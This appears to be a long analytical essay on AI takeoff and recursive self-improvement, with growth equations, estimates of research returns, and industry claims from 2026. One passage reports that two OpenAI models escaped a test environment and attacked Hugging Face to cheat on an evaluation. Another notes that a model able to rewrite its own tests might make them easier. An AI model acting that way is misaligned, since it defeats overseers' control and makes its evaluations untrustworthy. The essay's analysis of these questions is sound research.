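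Suppose AI capability, measured on some scale, doubles every 12 months. It grows 32-fold in five years and by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a century, but it is still finite at every date.

Now suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after that takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The total time is

12 + 12 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.8² + 12 × 0.8³ + …

Multiplying this sum by 0.8 gives the same sum without its first term, which is 12 months. Those 12 months are therefore 0.2 times the sum, so the sum is 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

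| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Growth so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 | 2× |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 21.6 | 4× |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 40.3 | 32× |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 53.6 | about 1,000× |
| 20th | 5 days | 59.3 | about 1 million× |
| 30th | 14 hours | 59.9 | about 1 billion× |
| 100th | 8 thousandths of a second | just under 60 | about 10³⁰× |

No physical process can follow this table to the end. The hundredth doubling would have to happen in less time than light takes to cross the United States, so data centers on the two coasts couldn't exchange a message before it ended. The pattern would probably break much sooner. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the formula would allow too little time for the eighth doubling, and growth would fall behind it after about 47 months, at 128 times the starting level. Some improvements don't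 need a training run, but all of them need computation, which takes energy, equipment and time. Sixty months is best read as the date by which the formula must have stopped describing real growth.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's (2005) book, models the growth of knowledge, W. If W grows at a rate proportional to itself, its growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to W raised to a power *a* greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a finite time, because each doubling takes 2^(1−*a*) times as long as the last. With *a* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a process whose first doubling took 12 months would reach infinity after 24. The 0.8 in the table corresponds to an *a* of about 1.32, so the exponent doesn't have to be far above 1 to produce that ratio.

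Kurzweil rejected this kind of growth for the real world because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine given finite matter and energy. He thought the historical data fit a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doublings get shorter, but not quickly enough to add up to a finite time. Doublings of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on (12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5…), follow roughly this pattern. There are 82 of them in the first 60 months, but their total length grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Shortening doublings are therefore not enough to show that a process is heading for a mathematical singularity.

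Most people who expect a singularity don't need one in that sense. The philosopher Max More, in a dialogue with Kurzweil (*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*), described a version he called a surge, in which the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity." When the writer Kevin Kelly objected that exponential curves are smooth and have no special point, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed and conceded that the singularity "is not a discrete event." He said his metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it hard to see in from outside.

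### Takeoff without a singularity, and the reverse

In a hypothetical lab, AI's first contributions make research 50% faster. The models produced by this faster research speed it up by another 25%, the next ones by 12.5%, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Research gets faster with every generation, but its pace levels off at about 2.4 times the original. This is a takeoff by the onset definition, because AI improved AI in every round. But if the old pace was steady, the new one is too, and it need not be hard to predict.

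A singularity could also come without AI improving itself. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one was an intelligent computer. The others were large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a superhuman AI from nothing, and he suspected that the Internet might bring on the singularity first.

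Kurzweil's version of the singularity needs no distinct onset. By his figures, computing power for a given price doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. No AI was designing its successors during most of that time. Kurzweil attributed the shorter doubling times to investment, which rose as computing became more cost-effective. The industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to over a trillion dollars in revenue. From this trend he calculated that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049.

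In Kurzweil's account, self-improvement speeds up a trend that was already under way, and the date it starts has no special importance. He wrote in 2005 that "we are now in the early stages of this transition." In the 2005 chapter, he imagines scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who find ways to become more intelligent still. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as predicting "stunning rates of progress" once humans are out of the loop of AI development.

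### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman began his June 2025 essay with a sentence that uses the language of both the singularity and a takeoff: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The second half is a claim about causes, and he gave some evidence for it. Scientists were telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and some of their research was on AI. He also described two feedback loops outside the lab: revenue from AI was paying for more data centers, and robots might one day build other robots and the factories that make their chips.

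The first half is harder to interpret. Altman seems to have used "event horizon" to mean a point of no return that people can cross without feeling anything unusual. Nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can come back out. An event horizon is also a boundary that nobody can see past, but that meaning fits poorly with his predictions about the years beyond it. He predicted systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and he wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

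Later in the essay, Altman describes progress as a single smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards." This view belongs to the accelerating change school, in which a starting point matters least. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so nobody could find the start of a takeoff from the curve's shape. Altman could still be right that a takeoff had started, but only because of what was driving the curve.

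Altman's "gentle" singularity may also fail the usual test for a singularity, which is that change outruns people's ability to adapt. He expected wonders to become routine and people to adapt to almost anything. If people do adapt, there is no singularity by that test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the essay's publication but, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

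### The announcements of 2026

A year later Altman dropped the distinction, saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who had said the same in January, repeated the claim. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st." Jack Clark of Anthropic told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, speaking of "the foothills of the singularity."

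Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that new incorporations through Stripe had more than doubled since January, and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, the company's biggest jump ever. Across the United States, the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed about flat, which suggests that AI agents were doing work that founders used to hire people to do. These effects are large but foreseeable. They would look the same whether AI or human researchers had improved the agents, so they aren't evidence for or against a takeoff.

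Altman's remark came days after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put the claim to Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson answered that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. That is a sensible reading of the incident, but it relies on yet another definition, based on whether people can control the AI. Whether an AI can be controlled is independent of whether it can improve itself.

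Clark (2026) made the most careful case, in a speech reprinted in *Import AI 477*. He took the singularity to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His examples were AI's contributions to longstanding mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. Mathematics fits his definition best. Kahn reports that after OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October, some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through the proofs, so in that field people can't keep up for now. For science as a whole, Clark said that the pace would increase in the coming years. If the singularity is that fast pace and most of it is still ahead, then only the process that will produce it has begun, and Clark was using the older word for something much closer to a takeoff. He also mentioned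 in passing that AI was contributing to its own development, which is the onset claim itself.

By late November the proposed threshold had changed again. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) suggested that the beginning of the singularity might look like a single week of AI news. That week, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory. These results show how capable AI has become at mathematics, but they would be evidence of self-improvement only if the same abilities were also making the next models better.

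Skeptics mostly objected to the idea of a single moment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has advanced much further on some than on others. He doubted that later generations would identify any one moment as the singularity, and considered "foothills" a safer word. Someone could accept all of this and still think a takeoff had begun, because a takeoff requires progress only in the abilities used to make AI.

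### Why alignment researchers moved away from the word

Yudkowsky's research institute once embraced the term "singularity" and ran a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. But his 2007 essay describes two problems with it. He found it "very annoying" when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste," because an argument for one then seemed to support the others. He was more annoyed by what he called apocalyptism, in which people who knew only that some nerds expected an enormous event concluded that it was a religion. Other critics compared the singularity to the Christian Rapture. Researchers who wanted colleagues to take a technical problem seriously therefore had good reason to choose a different word.

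The idea of a horizon is also a poor basis for research. If nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human AI, nobody can prepare for it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, need to ask questions about takeoff, such as how long the transition will last, how many developers will be involved and what they could still correct along the way. LessWrong's glossary now describes "singularity" as a term with several meanings and refers readers to narrower entries, including those on the intelligence explosion and on hard and soft takeoff.

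The older word, "singularity," never disappeared. The AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 used it more or less interchangeably with "takeoff," and chief executives brought it back into the news in 2026. Even the Collisons called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" in the letter announcing that the singularity had arrived.

"Takeoff" is narrower, but at least one of Yudkowsky's complaints about "singularity" applies to it too. He objected to definitions given without an argument, such as an old one that identified the singularity with the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He wanted to know what followed from reaching such a point. The same question applies to the onset of AI self-improvement, and the answer depends on what the AI is improving and how much each improvement contributes to the next.

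## What counts as an AI improving itself?

People use the phrase "AI improving itself" for a program that rewrites its own code, a model that makes its own training data, AI agents that tune the training of another model, a model that designs its successor, and a company whose staff and AI systems together build better AI. The date of takeoff depends on which of these count, because one was happening nearly a decade ago and another hasn't fully happened yet.

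### Five kinds of self-improvement

The classic case is a program that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called such a program a "seed AI" and compared it with human culture, in which each discovery makes further discoveries easier but human brains stay much the same. He called this cultural process weak self-improvement. A seed AI would be capable of strong self-improvement, because its gains would also increase the intelligence producing them.

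Current models don't work on themselves in this way. Their abilities depend on billions of numbers that neither people nor the models can read and edit like ordinary code. But an agent can rewrite its harness (the instructions, tools and memory around the model). The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that does this, raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of changes to its own code. The model stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the harness.

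Models can also make their own training data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself. In a method called STaR, a language model writes out solutions to math problems with known answers, then trains on the solutions that reached the right answer. The checking matters because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stagnate or get worse, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

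AlphaZero improved itself in a straightforward sense, yet few people would say that AI takeoff began with it in 2017. Getting better at chess doesn't help anyone build AI. As AlphaZero got stronger, it had better games to learn from, but people had designed its training procedure, which never changed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as improving both an agent's ability to solve tasks and the mechanisms that produce further improvement, and AlphaZero did very little of the second.

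Agents that tune a training run come closer to AI development. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent changes a training script, trains a tiny language model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model does better. The agent kept 20 of roughly 700 changes. Together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, and they worked on a model twice as deep. Anthropic runs a similar test whenever it releases a model, asking Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't translate into real training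 speedups.

In both examples the agent improves a small model that will never replace it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) would therefore exclude them from its census of self-improving systems. To qualify, a system must use evidence from its own runs to modify its own data, harness or weights, and the modified system must carry out the next round. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets those conditions. Autoresearch would meet them only if someone applied its discoveries to the agent's own successor.

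Companies have begun using AI to improve AI. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to improve chip design and AI training, according to *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI Starts Building Itself"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose algorithms and an automatic test picks the best. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had played an important part in its own creation, with early versions helping to monitor and debug the training. Under the article's standard for full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the AI must find a shortcoming, propose an improvement, make the change, submit it to independent evaluation, and repeat the process with less human work each time. The article judges the public cases to be partial or weak RSI by that standard.

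| Case | What changes | What carries out the next round |
|---|---|---|
| A program rewrites its code | Its harness, in current systems | The changed program |
| A model makes its training data | Its weights | The retrained model, under a procedure people designed |
| Agents tune a training run | Another model's training code | The same agents |
| A model designs its successor | The next model | The successor |
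| A company uses AI to build AI | Any part of AI development | The staff, with better AI |

### Who decides what counts as better

Whatever an AI is improving, someone or something has to judge whether a change made it better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers partly by who or what does the judging. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, picks the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the AI generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all of the papers belong to the second group, although the survey could not include methods that AI companies had not published.

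Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded improvement, which is measured against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, in which the AI changes the standard as well. A model that revises a program until it passes a set of tests is doing the bounded kind. If the model could also rewrite the tests, it might find a better way to recognize good programs, or it might just make the tests easier.

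Earlier work cited in the survey found that language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without an outside check, and that their attempts sometimes made the answers worse. Most newer systems therefore rely on such a check, such as running the code or looking up the facts. Chen and colleagues call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability." An AI can evidently become better at improving things while its developers give it less independence, which is a problem for any definition that measures self-improvement by autonomy.

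### Full autonomy or a faster lab

Under Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI must design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*.

A looser criterion requires only that AI speed up AI R&D. Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as AI "facilitating its own research & development process." They think weak loops of this kind, with people still involved, are "arguably already at play." Their examples include automated searches for better model designs and AI-assisted chip design, for which they cite research from 2021.

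These criteria put the onset years apart. Anthropic's staff were pasting code from chatbots into their work in 2023, so by the loose criterion takeoff had begun by then, or by 2021 if chip design counts. By the strict criterion, it hadn't begun when Anthropic published its essay in June 2026. *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* reports that Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to create its successor with no human involvement. If that happened in December 2028, the two dates would be at least five years apart.

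A takeoff date set by either criterion might not fall near the period when progress sped up most. The loose criterion counts AI help too slight to matter. The strict one excludes a lab where AI does everything except choose the research direction, though Anthropic argues such a lab would still see compounding acceleration. Under the strict criterion, AI could therefore improve very quickly for years before takeoff began, or without takeoff ever beginning.

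### An open problem and 129 detours

Two results in Anthropic's essay help show how much of the distance between the criteria AI had covered by the spring of 2026.

For the first, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share recovered of the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If those two results were 60 and 80 points, recovering 23% of the gap would mean scoring about 65, and recovering 97% would mean about 79. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

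If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents put in ten times as many hours, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour. But each agent-hour cost about $22.50 in compute, and a company can buy as many as it can afford. Anthropic reports more serious limits. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so this wasn't autonomous research in the strict sense. The result also "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models." That matters even under the loose criterion, because a method that works poorly on full-size models would do little to improve the next Claude.

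The second result concerns research judgment. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for the best model available in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

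Anthropic cautions that this isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and AI judgment, because it deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong. To check whether the judge was biased, it also tested 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them. If these figures are taken at face value, a model would do as well as the researchers overall only if the researchers went wrong about two-thirds of the time (64% of two-thirds plus 20% of one-third is about half).

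An AI with this record could still speed up research, because a researcher can take its suggestion when it looks better and ignore it otherwise. An AI working alone would have nobody to overrule it when its idea was worse. The findings therefore support the claim that AI can help with research judgment much more strongly than the claim that it could take over that judgment.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which agents did much worse. Researchers gave them the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, and human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but didn't respond to feedback or change course when an approach was obviously failing. They had to work out what evidence would answer the question, whereas Anthropic's agents had a score to raise.

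### Telling RSI from routine development

AI companies all use software to build AI, and much of that software is now AI itself, so policy groups need a way to distinguish recursive self-improvement (RSI) from ordinary work. In December 2026, Krystal Jackson examined how to do this and which arrangements need stronger safeguards in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for a US nonprofit. Jackson works on the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which defines RSI as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable," after which the improved version must make further improvements.

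In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. By the institute's definition, this was routine development unless the fixes made Claude itself more capable. Suppose instead that Claude found a better training method, Anthropic used it to train the next Claude, and that model found another. This would fit the definition much better, even if people approved every step.

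A takeoff dated this way would start later than under the loose criterion and probably earlier than under the strict one. The date would still be vague, because the Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to develop through many compounding improvements instead of a single breakthrough, and "meaningfully" could refer to a gain of almost any size. If a researcher takes an idea from Claude, adds three of her own and trains a better model, it is also hard to say whether the AI improved itself or the researcher improved it with some help.

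### Is there a "self" to improve?

A model that helps people build its successor does not itself change, so it is odd to say that it improved *itself*. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and points out that the answer depends on how people draw the boundary around the system. He also raises a practical objection, which is that something has to generate the signal that guides improvement and change it when it stops being useful. He argues that a model can't yet produce equally good signals for every layer of its own architecture. Many agents with the same training also tend to converge on the same ideas. He expects that, without outside direction, the loop would add distortion with each pass, like a microphone that picks up its own speaker.

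Genewein and colleagues use "self" in "a purely structural way," meaning only that the process acts on itself, and say that "auto-improvement" would do just as well. On this reading, what improves can be a line of models or a whole research operation. They describe three ways this improvement can happen: AI can produce better code and designs, it can produce data and tools that later systems reuse, or a group of AIs can divide up the work and use the resources they save to specialize further. In the third case, the group could become more capable even if none of its members did.

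A structural reading also lets us ask how much of AI's help gets back into AI development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calls the fraction that survives the whole development process "operational closure." If AI's ideas could make research 40% faster but only a quarter of that benefit gets through testing and into the next model, the actual gain is 10%. A lab full of people who evaluate and adopt AI's work efficiently can have higher closure than an autonomous system whose output keeps failing its tests.

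This answers the objection about identity, but it makes "self" so broad that it covers a company and its employees. It doesn't answer Salvaggio's point about signals. Genewein and colleagues themselves consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers, and think self-improvement might stall or degenerate if feedback can't keep up with it. That is a reason to doubt how far the process can go, but it doesn't show that it hasn't started.

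### Did companies loosen the definition?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Matt Heusser (2026) accuses AI companies of having "subtly changed the definition" of recursive self-improvement. He traces the term to Yudkowsky's 2002 paper and argues that it originally meant an AI training itself to become better and better, but now means an AI that sets up and runs the training of a new model. Heusser calls this equivocation, because the public hears the dramatic meaning while the companies can say they meant the modest one.

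In that paper, an AI can count as improving itself while people are still involved. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that improves one of its features becomes partly the source of that feature, "in partnership with the original programmers." He expected early self-improvement to involve small parts of the system, with the programmers supplying clear measures of success and doing most of the work overall. He divided development into stages. At one, the AI may have taken over much of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. At the next, the AI makes roughly the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but less well. Progress could continue without them only beyond the stages he listed.

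An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay says "humans have ideas" and the models then implement and test them about ten times faster than before. This is very close to the earlier of those two stages. The 129 detours suggest Claude may be starting on the later one.

Other sources emphasize full autonomy more. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that rewrites its source code "without human intervention," and Anthropic's definition is about as strict. Anthropic's stated definition therefore allows less human involvement than the 2002 paper did, and Heusser's charge against it fails.

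The charge is stronger regarding how the improvement happens. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that understood its own design well enough to rework it, and he thought true recursive self-improvement (RSI) would come only after the AI had gained considerable general intelligence. Companies now use the same term for models that help with long, expensive training runs but understand little about their own inner workings. OpenAI, in describing early signs of RSI, and Altman, in describing a "larval version," also use the term more loosely than Anthropic defines it.

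Yudkowsky also warned in his paper that an AI that has improved a few small parts of itself may benefit from a second round of gains without being able to produce a third. He expected the second-round gains to be small at first, "not on the same order as improvements made by the human programmers."

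## When does the feedback loop sustain itself?

Yudkowsky's warning about second-round gains that never lead to a third is a warning about size. AI can improve AI, and the process can still fade. Suppose AI helps a lab make one gain, and each gain causes a further gain k times as large. Measured against the first gain, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, an initial gain of 1 is followed by gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of 2, so feedback doubles the lab's progress. At k = 1, each round adds as much as the last and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

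A k below 1 can still produce a large total gain. With k = 0.9, the lab ends up with ten times its original gain, but reaching 90% of that takes more than 20 rounds, or over ten years if each round takes six months.

### More researchers, harder problems

The size of k depends on a race. Better AI adds to the research effort, while the easy improvements run out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses this in one line:

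rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and the AI put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplied all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stayed constant, its intelligence would grow at a constant percentage rate. The outcome therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves, which the formula does not specify.

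Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the race with an imaginary lab that has a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the lab knows how to run its AI on half the computing power, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Now suppose the later doublings take only three papers and then four and a half. The first of these takes a month and a half and the second a little over a month, and if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight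 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the lab speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

### The returns to research

Economists have a standard equation for this race, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 theory of growth by the economist Charles Jones. Leaving out a constant, it is

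dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add to progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep improving software at a constant percentage rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily, so in practice β is well above zero.

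The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. At r = 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as good, and at r = 0.5 it makes software about 1.4 times as good.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a lab can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

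dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × A^λ = A^(1+λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to." Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is greater than 1. At r = 1 the growth rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls.

If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.89 when r = 1.2 (β ≈ 0.83) and about 1.19 when r = 0.8 (β = 1.25).

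| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| 3rd doubling | 17.0 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| 5th doubling | 24.0 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Growth after five years | 14× | 32× | 113× |

The three cases look much alike at first. A rough measurement could easily miss the difference between a second doubling of 10.7 months and one of 14.3, yet after five years the software in one column is eight times as good as in the other. (The last column is another finite-time pattern, like the 60-month example, and would have to break down before about month 110.)

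Progress can also be very fast while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson imagine a case where r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double when research is first fully automated. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. That is within about a factor of two of their rough estimate of the present pace, which includes gains from more and better chips.

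### What r might be

Researchers estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
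| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The method can be rough. The last figure, 4, comes from dividing the 28% annual rise in efficiency on the median type of problem by the annual growth of about 7% in American employment and degrees in computing. Eth and Davidson consider the image recognition estimate, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant of the Epoch figures to advanced AI.

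They then estimate that counting improvements developers add after a model's main training might as much as double r, and that counting new abilities as well as cheaper versions of old ones might double it again. This makes their best guess for r roughly 1 to 4. But this history comes from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that full automation would lead to accelerating progress through software alone.

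*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are about 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

Using the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling after full automation would take 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. That estimate depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas in the usual theory, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

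It is hard to know whether such estimates are too high or too low. The gains they attribute to researchers may have depended on growing computing power, which would make r look too high. Most leave out improvements in post-training and tools, which would make it look too low. They usually measure research effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which could skew r in either direction. They also track the cost of *training* a model, while the number of AI researchers a lab can deploy depends on the cost of *running* one. The equation also treats a better AI as more copies of the old one. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in ability are worth more than the equation implies.

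### Before AI does everything

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues work out what the loop needs while people are still involved. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, ask whether growth in AI capabilities, which has been rapid for five years, will accelerate. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in staff, chips or any other outside input.

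Their model follows an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if

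r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Among past models, doubling training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency gives the same gain. On these numbers, the loop sustains itself if each extra point adds about 15% to research effort. Doubling efficiency would then roughly double research effort, which at r = 1 is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

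For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speedup from using Claude, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

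The product in their condition plays the same role as k in the toy model. At 9% a point, it is about 0.6. If it stayed at that value, feedback would eventually make software improve a little over twice as fast as it would from growth in outside inputs alone, and the speedup would then level off.

The result depends heavily on r. If r were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, each point would need to add only about 8%, so the 9% estimate would be over the line. If r were 0.5, each point would need to add about 31%. Nobody knows r to within a factor of two, so the calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for telling which side of the line they are on.

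Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, because AI will probably help with some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even if that step came to need no compute, the total would only halve. AI might similarly become much better at work that a computer can check, such as optimizing code, but not at messier work. The loop could then sustain itself inside the labs with little effect on the wider economy.

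Better AI can also strengthen the loop by earning more revenue, which buys more chips and data. The combined loop may pass the threshold even if software improvements alone would not. This route is slower because chips take time to build.

### A reproduction number for AI

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

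reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of the productivity benefit that reaches the next model. Suppose the share that gets through makes research 10% more productive, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The reproduction number is 10/8, or 1.25, so the gain leads to a larger one. If progress becomes 12.5% harder instead, the number is 0.8 and the effect dies away.

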